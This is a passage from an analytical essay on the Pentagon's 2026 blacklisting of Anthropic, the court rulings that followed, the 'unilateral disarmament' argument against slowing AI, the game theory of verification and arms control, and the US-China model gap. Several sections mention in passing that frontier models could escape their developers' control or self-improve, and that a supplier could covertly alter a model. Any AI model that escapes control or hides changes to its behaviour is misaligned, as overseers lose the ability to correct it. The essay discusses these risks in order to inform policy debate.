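|---|---|---|
| Background | A defence procurement power that grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which has exclusive jurisdiction |
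| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Michael complained on 10 September that Anthropic had "forum-shopped" by suing in liberal northern California. Anthropic did choose that court for its challenge to the first designation, but the 2018 law gave it no choice of court for the second. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin had already provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they violated the First Amendment, because the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth, because it gave the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the older law. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his authority. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not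 that it could use a security law to make an example of a critic.

Her reasoning depended heavily on Michael's memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could do neither. Once the model is on a military system, it does not change and the company cannot access it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department would test before using.

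The government then argued instead that a new model might contain hidden changes. It conceded that in this respect Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, a system whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining difference was that the department did not trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that distrust too, because Michael kept negotiating after calling the company hostile, and the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

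Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable concern about contracts, and it would justify buying from another supplier, which Lin did not object to. It does not explain why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

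The memorandum is also in tension with Michael's speech in September. In March he had written that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael did not strictly contradict himself, because he was worried about a supplier tampering with its model, while Coxon was worried about a model turning against everyone. But both worries arise because nobody can yet inspect a model and be sure what it will do. If that problem is serious enough to help justify excluding a supplier, it deserves a better answer than "fear of change". The models that replaced Claude have the same problem.

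Lin's ruling also matters for Michael's third remedy, engagement with the government, which helps only if companies are frank about what their models might do. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the risks. Their fear was reasonable, although Amodei, Altman and Musk still backed a slowdown two weeks after the ruling.

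### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Michael called the Washington case "more important" and expected a friendlier hearing in what he described as "more of a national security-oriented forum". He had some grounds for optimism, because in April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

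At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, were sympathetic to the government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," and Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable."

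On 25 September, fifteen days after Michael's speech, Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The main question was whether a company can be a supply-chain risk without meaning any harm. Anthropic argued that Congress had written the 2018 law against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that "manipulate" and "deny" in the law's definition require no bad motive, because "manipulate" could mean to operate or control a system skilfully and "deny" could mean to decline to allow something. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a phrase quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

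Henderson read the same definition as a list of deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure American suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a narrower purpose.

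The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the conflict with Lin's ruling. Lin had found that the government violated the Constitution, whereas Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under either the 2018 law or the Constitution. The courts reached opposite conclusions mainly because they differed on how far judges should defer to the Pentagon on national security.

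Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. Vincent reports that they called the designation a pretext and pointed out that the department had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. They also argued that the ruling sets the rule for every defence contractor in the country, because no other court can review designations under the 2018 law.

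On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small basis for a forecast. The petition still seemed to be pending in early December, so the second designation remained in force and kept Anthropic out of new Pentagon contracts, regardless of Lin's decision on the first.

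### Moving the work to other suppliers

The Pentagon began moving work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. In August, officials had told the New York Times that close to 100% of the military systems that once used Claude had replaced it. That figure implies a more complete break than Michael's, but the two may not be comparable, since the August figure counts systems and Michael's measures the amount of work.

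In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being. A Pentagon official called the second message temporary and said the ban itself was absolute.

Despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, kept using Mythos on what officials called an experimental basis to find weaknesses in the networks of the American military and foreign adversaries. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos because of the ban would have been "unilateral disarmament". Stanley later used the same phrase, in September, to argue against slowing AI development.

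Michael told the New York Times in May that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on one company. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, and would be even if Anthropic had accepted every term. A department with four suppliers is less vulnerable if one goes bankrupt, raises prices, or pauses work for safety reasons.

### Michael's motives

Michael had a stake in discrediting Anthropic. He had negotiated with the company, written the case for the designation and seen a judge reject it two weeks before he spoke. The more important appeal was still pending. In May, the same New York Times reporter had asked him whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favour, and he answered "not at the Department of War". In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the dispute a "kerfuffle" that was over. Michael said he was glad that Anthropic had "fixed their issues with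 the rest of the government", but made clear that the Pentagon's position had not changed.

The lawsuit is a poor explanation for Michael's answer to Coxon. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, so an official who only wanted to hurt the company could have agreed with him. Michael's job also includes speeding up the adoption of AI, and he would probably have dismissed a similar warning from someone at Google. Lin's finding of retaliation concerned what Trump and Hegseth's department did in February and March, not a speech in September, and the D.C. Circuit has since taken the opposite view of the constitutional claims.

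Michael's motives don't determine whether he was right. Dismissing his view because he was in a legal fight with Anthropic would repeat his own mistake of explaining why people hold a belief instead of examining whether it is true. The dispute is a reason to look for evidence from people on both sides who have less at stake.

Anthropic's two limits restrict how the military may use existing models and would not have slowed the development of new ones. Anthropic announced Mythos about six weeks after refusing Hegseth's terms. A company could also allow the Pentagon every lawful use of its models and still develop new ones more slowly. OpenAI came close to doing both. It announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the day the department broke with Anthropic, and in September Altman backed a slower pace.

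## The argument that a slowdown would be unilateral disarmament

Emil Michael thought the danger was exaggerated, while Cameron Stanley and Troy Meink argued that a slowdown would itself be dangerous because the country's rivals would gain from it. Their argument reached the press after Amodei had published his plan. A person could believe everything Coxon wrote about the risks of AI and still accept it.

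### Stanley's and Meink's statements

Stanley said of the calls to slow AI development that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported on the evening of 23 September. Stanley did not name a rival or a proposal in that remark. Amodei could have agreed with it, since he had ruled out any unilateral slowdown long enough to let China pull ahead. The remark counts against Amodei's plan only if China would gain the lead while the United States slowed down, and if developing the next model more slowly is like giving up a weapon.

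Meink's statement appeared about a week earlier. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he called winning the AI race and staying ahead in it probably one of the country's most important tasks, both militarily and economically. He added that the United States cannot lose this race. According to the newspaper, the department argues that a slower pace would create an opening for America's adversaries.

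The claim that the country cannot afford to lose is about how bad losing would be. It doesn't address how likely a given slowdown is to cause a loss, and that likelihood differs greatly between a delay of two weeks and a delay of two years. Competition between armed forces also usually lacks the finish line that the image of a race suggests, after which the loser has no second chance.

Stanley also said that month, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, that America's allies in NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership "don't have the resources that we do." He said they also lacked the experience and the scale, and that his office was helping them avoid mistakes the Pentagon had made. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) dates the remark to Wednesday 9 September, but the Guardian's report, whose opening appears in AInauten's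 *US allies lack resources to keep pace on AI*, dates it to Tuesday, the day of Coxon's post.

If Stanley is right about the allies, no friendly country could take the lead while American laboratories slowed down, so a one-sided slowdown would expose the whole alliance. His remark also makes an agreement among democracies look easier to reach, because nearly all the companies that would have to sign it are American.

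"AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," Stanley said at the DefenseTalks conference on 22 September, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. He meant computing capacity, which he thought too scarce in both the Pentagon and industry, and he did not mention any loss of control. He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job so that they would cost less to run.

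### Earlier uses of the argument

People once openly supported "unilateral disarmament". The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Opponents turned the phrase into an accusation of naivety, and American politicians now use it for almost any restraint that the other side does not share, such as a candidate's refusal to take large donations.

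The Pentagon rejected calls for an AI pause three years before Stanley spoke. In March 2023 an open letter, whose signatories included Musk, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, responded at an intelligence conference in St. Louis on 24 May. He said some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", and his reply was "No", for both the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. He argued that a pause risked ceding the lead to China or Russia (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

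The letter had asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key actors, so Sherman was rejecting a one-sided version of it. He was also speaking for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, while the letter was addressed to AI laboratories. Still, his answer shows that the argument predates the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic and that officials of both parties have found it convincing.

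Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense in the Obama administration, made this argument much more fully that October in *Foreign Affairs*. In *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy, 2023), she argued that American progress could not be stopped, because the mathematics of AI is known everywhere, the skills have spread, and curiosity and profit drive the work. Trying to stop would also be a mistake, she wrote, because China was working hard to overtake the United States, especially in military uses. If China succeeded, its forces might operate at a tempo the United States could not match, and its attacks on American networks would become more dangerous. Flournoy disclosed that she had advised Shield AI and Rhombus Power, two companies that sell AI to the military.

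She concluded that "the Pentagon needs to accelerate—not slow—its adoption of responsible AI". She was writing about adoption, while the people she was answering had called for a pause in development, so her conclusion is compatible with much of what Amodei proposed three years later.

In May 2026, President Trump dropped a draft order that would have made companies submit their models for a safety review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, David Sacks and others had persuaded him that the 90 days it required would help Chinese competitors. The former official who spoke of "unilateral disarmament" in August meant giving up Anthropic's Mythos model. That use is closer to the literal meaning than Stanley's, since the National Security Agency would have been handing back a working tool.

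On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the need to stay ahead but said that laboratories should answer for what they create. Qi (2026) reports both remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in China's state-run Global Times.

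### The premises

None of these short statements sets the argument out in full. To reach the conclusion that the United States should not slow down, it needs four premises:

- More capable AI gives a country decisively more military power.
- China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
- A country that loses the lead cannot win it back.
- Racing is less dangerous than falling behind.

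In their quoted remarks, Stanley and Meink gave reasons only for AI's military value. Sherman named the rivals who would continue AI development but did not explain why they would refuse to stop. Michael addressed the danger of racing only by attributing the fear of it to a fear of change. None of them explained why a lost lead could not be regained.

Stanley has called warfighting, intelligence and office operations the country's "three trump cards that no other country has", according to GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. *Pentagon Overhaul*, a news report on a congressional hearing in May, says he told Congress that the military had already deployed AI extensively. Meink's foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls AI essential to American dominance in air and space.

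These are reasons to use AI. Meink's foreword says that his department's focus is "not on developing AI for its own sake" but on getting working tools to the people who fight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* predicts that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the race. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment attributes the slow pace of peacetime adoption to entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base, and expects most of the barriers to fall only in a total war with an equally powerful enemy. If the paper is right, a force that makes good use of last year's model may well beat one that has this year's model and hardly uses it. The Next Web cites Ukraine, which has gained ground with cheap autonomous weapons that it improves every few weeks, using far less computing power than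 the United States has.

The premise is strongest for cyber operations. The National Security Agency began using Mythos within months, without having to build equipment or train troops first. The Pentagon has also shortened some of the delays in adopting new models. An official told the New York Times that it had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after the commercial release. As the military adopts new models faster, a slowdown at the laboratories delays it more directly.

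**China's response.** Flournoy's reasons were that Beijing can direct money wherever it likes, encourages the theft of foreign technology, and lets its army draw freely on civilian companies. These are evidence that China wants to catch up, but weaker evidence about whether it would join a slowdown that applied to both countries. A government can compete hard and still prefer a limit on both sides, as the Soviet Union did with missiles.

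Some evidence points the other way. Chinese officials have talked privately about some form of arms control for AI, according to the New York Times report. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that Washington cannot get China to engage on nuclear weapons or missile defence, but that "they appear more interested in the case of AI". He thinks they see the United States as ahead in capability. This interest does not mean China would agree to arms control, and the Chinese experts Qi quotes believe that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of containing China.

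The historical record counts against the premise that a country cannot catch up once it falls behind. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Flournoy's argument that nobody can stop American progress also weakens the premise, because if the mathematics and the skills are everywhere, a country that is behind can use them to catch up.

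Self-improving AI is the best reason to think that this time would be different. The country with the better systems would improve them faster, and a lead of a few months could grow until no other country could catch up. An official who makes this argument has to accept that self-improving AI may be close, which is what Coxon and Amodei were warning about. It is hard to treat that prospect as a reason for haste while also calling it a "doom loop".

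Defence officials can describe the harm of falling behind from experience, such as broken codes or lost ships, but nobody has experience of an AI system escaping human control on a large scale. Comparing the two dangers requires an estimate of both, though the Pentagon naturally gives more weight to the one it knows. Flournoy did try to weigh both. She conceded that models could pick the wrong targets or mislead planners and that an enemy could corrupt their data, and she wanted rigorous testing to limit those risks. But these are mostly risks of using AI badly in war, and testing an individual weapon would do little about a frontier model that escaped from its developer.

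Governments can also overestimate the danger of falling behind. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the "missile gap" was in America's favour. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares that episode to the present and argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge China's capabilities. Whether he is right depends on the size of the lead and what sustains it.

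The Pentagon plans on the assumption that it is in a race. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 mentions "the AI arms race" on its fifth page, in a passage about system architecture. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth treats the race as settled when nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning. The memorandum is a procurement order, so its failure to defend the strategy behind it proves little by itself. Singh's point about measurement is more serious, because the companies that supply the figures also profit from the race.

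### An example with two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show how much the argument depends on the comparison of dangers. Suppose two countries can each either slow down or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one country, and the other country faces the same scores.

| Danger that racing creates for both | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race | Best choice |
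|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Serious | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Do what the rival does |
| Severe | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

When the shared danger is small, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Both countries therefore race and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by slowing down together.

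When the danger is serious, a country that races alone still wins, but the victory is worth only 2 because the country has to live with the danger it created. Each country now does best by matching its rival. If the rival slows down, slowing scores 3 and racing scores 2, and if the rival races, slowing scores 0 and racing scores 1. A country that does not know what its rival will do has to estimate the probability *p* that the rival slows down. Slowing then scores 3*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Two countries that both want to slow down may still race if each thinks the other will probably race.

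When the danger is severe, a race between two countries is so likely to cause a disaster that its expected payoff is −1. A country then does better by slowing down, even if its rival refuses to.

Stanley's phrase implies that slowing alone is worse than both sides racing. That is true if the danger is small or serious, where "slow alone" scores 0 and "both race" scores 1, but not if it is severe. Slowing down together scores 3 in every row, more than racing together, so the phrase is not an argument against a coordinated slowdown.

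The table scores slowing alone at 0, but it still accounts for a danger that reaches both countries, including the one that slowed down. Suppose, starting from the first row, that one racing country lowers each country's score by 2 points. Racing alone falls from 4 to 2, and slowing alone falls from 0 to −2. If a second racing country adds no further danger, the score when both race falls from 1 to −1, which is still a point better than slowing alone. If the second one lowers each country's score by another 2 points, the score when both race falls to −3, a point worse than slowing alone. Adding 2 points back to both scores for a world in which the rival races gives the second and third rows, and it does not affect which choice is better.

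If China is going to race anyway, the case for a unilateral slowdown depends on how much danger the United States would add by racing too. The Pentagon has a stronger argument here than the one its officials made. If a single careless country is enough to cause a catastrophe, slowing down alone gives up an advantage and adds very little safety. The argument is weaker if each country could independently lose control of its own models. Suppose each racing country has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 10% if one races and 19% if both do, so a country that slowed down alone would remove almost half the risk.

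Michael's and Stanley's positions also depend on each other more than they seem to. Stanley's conclusion is safest in the first row, where the shared danger is small, and Michael was the official who said the danger was small. Anyone unconvinced by Michael's dismissal of the danger has to reconsider Stanley's conclusion.

Real countries have more than two options. A country that slowed down only a little, as Amodei proposed, and stayed in front would score more than 0 even if its rival raced. The two sides are also in unequal positions. China may value a joint slowdown at less than 3, because it would stay second if both slowed down while the United States was ahead. Suppose the danger is serious and China values a joint slowdown at only 1. It would then race even if the United States slowed down, because racing alone is worth 2.

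### Cheating and verification

Defenders of the Pentagon's position have a good reply, which is that a coordinated slowdown protects the United States only if China keeps its side of the agreement. American companies would find it hard to cheat for long, because their employees talk to reporters and post on X. But a Chinese laboratory working for the state might announce a slowdown and carry on in secret. The United States would then be slowing down alone, and Stanley's phrase would be a fair description of the agreement.

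If the shared danger is small, the reply is correct about any agreement that rests on promises alone, because a country that cheats successfully scores 4 instead of 3. Inspection can change that. Suppose that a cheat has a probability *q* of being caught quickly, and that the other country responds by racing too, so that both score 1. Cheating then scores 4(1 − *q*) + *q* on average, or 4 − 3*q*, and honesty scores 3, so honesty is better when *q* is above one third. With these invented scores, the agreement would still hold if inspectors missed more than half of all violations.

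If the danger is serious, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping its word, because racing alone scores only 2. Inspection still matters, because each side will slow down only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

How quickly inspectors can detect a secret training programme matters as much as how likely they are to detect it. A country that kept to the agreement would have time to respond if they found the programme after a week, but might not if they took a year, particularly if AI had begun to improve itself. An agreement therefore needs inspections that can expose cheating before the violator gains a decisive lead.

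Large training runs need large data centres, which satellites can photograph, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. To check that, each country would need people inside the other's data centres or monitoring equipment that both trusted. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this at American companies, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon admitting Chinese inspectors to a building that also runs its classified models. China's army would presumably object to American inspectors too. Researchers can also find ways to get more from the same number of chips, and inspectors could not detect those discoveries.

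These are strong reasons not to sign an unverified agreement, but much weaker reasons to refuse to negotiate one or not to build inspection tools. An official who believes that coordination fails only because compliance can't be verified should be among the first to ask Congress for money to develop ways to verify it.

### The comparison with arms control

Stanley's wording invites a comparison with nuclear weapons. CIA Director John Ratcliffe had already called AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to the New York Times report. In nuclear terms, a slowdown would be closest to a limit on building new weapons, since disarmament means destroying existing ones.

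The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear precedent for what the Pentagon's defenders fear. The treaty, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development and possession of germ weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which Russia's President Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The United States kept to the treaty, so for almost twenty years the ban was close to unilateral.

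President Nixon disarmed unilaterally in the strict sense when he renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty existed. He did so partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that followed, which created a real danger but didn't shift the military balance. The harm from disarming alone depends on how much the weapon matters, so if AI is as decisive as Meink believes, the same mistake would do far more harm.

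Nuclear testing offers a closer parallel to a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 under an informal understanding. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests it had obviously prepared in advance. The United States resumed two weeks later with small underground tests but did not begin a large atmospheric series until the following spring. This supports the worry about being caught unprepared. The damage was not permanent, however, and in 1963 the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because these were harder to detect from abroad and the governments could not agree on inspections. Negotiators on AI could likewise begin with what outsiders can see, such as the size of data centres, and leave the rest for later.

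In 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of medium-range missiles and allow inspections inside each other's most secret facilities, which had looked impossible until then. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and stationed some permanently outside a missile factory. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019. The US government said it had detected a Russian violation, and it protested for years before leaving.

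Missiles are easier to count than AI models, which a thief or an employee can copy in an afternoon. The New York Times also reports that only governments controlled nuclear weapons, and that the basic technology has changed little in 80 years. Private companies, by contrast, build AI, sell it to anyone and update many of the strongest models weekly. Some nuclear treaties took seven years to negotiate, and an AI treaty that took that long would cover obsolete systems.

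The agreement between the two governments so far is closer to the germ-weapons ban than to the missile treaty. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding does not cover the pace of development.

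## Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

A slowdown would give China the lead only if it delayed American companies by more time than they are ahead. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months.

### The gap in months

Testers express the gap in months by finding the American model that the best Chinese model has just matched and counting the time between the two releases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran nine standard tests (Digital Today), which covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does the same for a model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released in June.

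CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so a model gains more from passing hard tests than easy ones. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

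The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used that index and a rival one from the company Artificial Analysis to place Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI of Beijing released on 16 July.

| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) with GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 |
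| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Kimi K3 is very good at these but did worse in advanced mathematics, where it scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. The forecast also depends on the index. If the trends up to July continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's.

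Kimi K3 beat the best American models in tests of building web pages, but China has not caught up in overall ability. Some people still took the model as proof that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes its release as resetting the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That article's headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

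Even on one index, the estimated gap between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed models since January. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, which sets out Epoch's method, treats an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model's estimated score had to be at least as high as the closed model's, the gap would be six months.

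Other analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily reported a record low of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school competition problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which has models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret, so developers cannot have trained their models on them.

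The gap has also widened at times. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News. Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (27 November 2026) that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

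All of these estimates measure how long ago American companies had what Chinese companies have now. A slowdown raises the question of how long China would need to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each take almost nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and that it would take 11 months on the trend for Chinese models as a whole. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that a five-month gap can take more than five months to close.

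Comparing only released models may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less computing power to build them. A lead of four to nine months fits most of the evidence, so eight months is a reasonable, if slightly generous, figure for an example.

### Chips, money and smuggling

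America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in finished models. In a single year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. OpenAI outspent them by even more. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion and China's was $12.4 billion, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out public money, which matters more in China.

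The US government began restricting exports of high-end chips to China in 2022. Chinese chipmakers are working to replace them, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* judged in November 2025 that China was still very far behind. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users. Chinese companies make up for some of this with efficient methods, and Kimi K3 is evidence that they can get close to the frontier.

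There is a dispute over how much of that success depended on American hardware. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, enforcing those controls more strictly could make the next model harder to build.

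Smuggled chips would be just as useful to China with or without an American slowdown, so they are a reason to enforce the export controls in either case. Amodei's plan would slow the improvement of models but let American companies keep building data centres, so they could end the slowdown with a larger advantage in computing power than they had at the start.

### Distillation

Chinese developers also use distillation to learn from the models they are trying to overtake. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger "teacher" model a large number of questions, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, so it can distil a closed model through an ordinary customer account. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) gives the example of Stanford researchers who spent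 $600 in 2023 teaching a small model to follow instructions this way.

Many developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank. Alibaba accounts for most of the exchanges, followed by MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts.

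How much distillation helps is less clear. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable for Kimi K3, but Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Kimi K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, copying Fable could have affected only the last stage of training.

Kimi K3's shortcomings in hacking tests are better evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that let the attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 did this with none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

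The Decoder suggests that distillation explains this weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude collects few good answers about hacking. The British and American testers had switched those filters off and saw abilities that a distiller could not. GLM-5.2 also fits this explanation, since its maker, Z.ai, is not among the four companies that Anthropic accused, and CAISI found the model only four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall. But two models are weak evidence, and Moonshot may have cared more about coding than about hacking.

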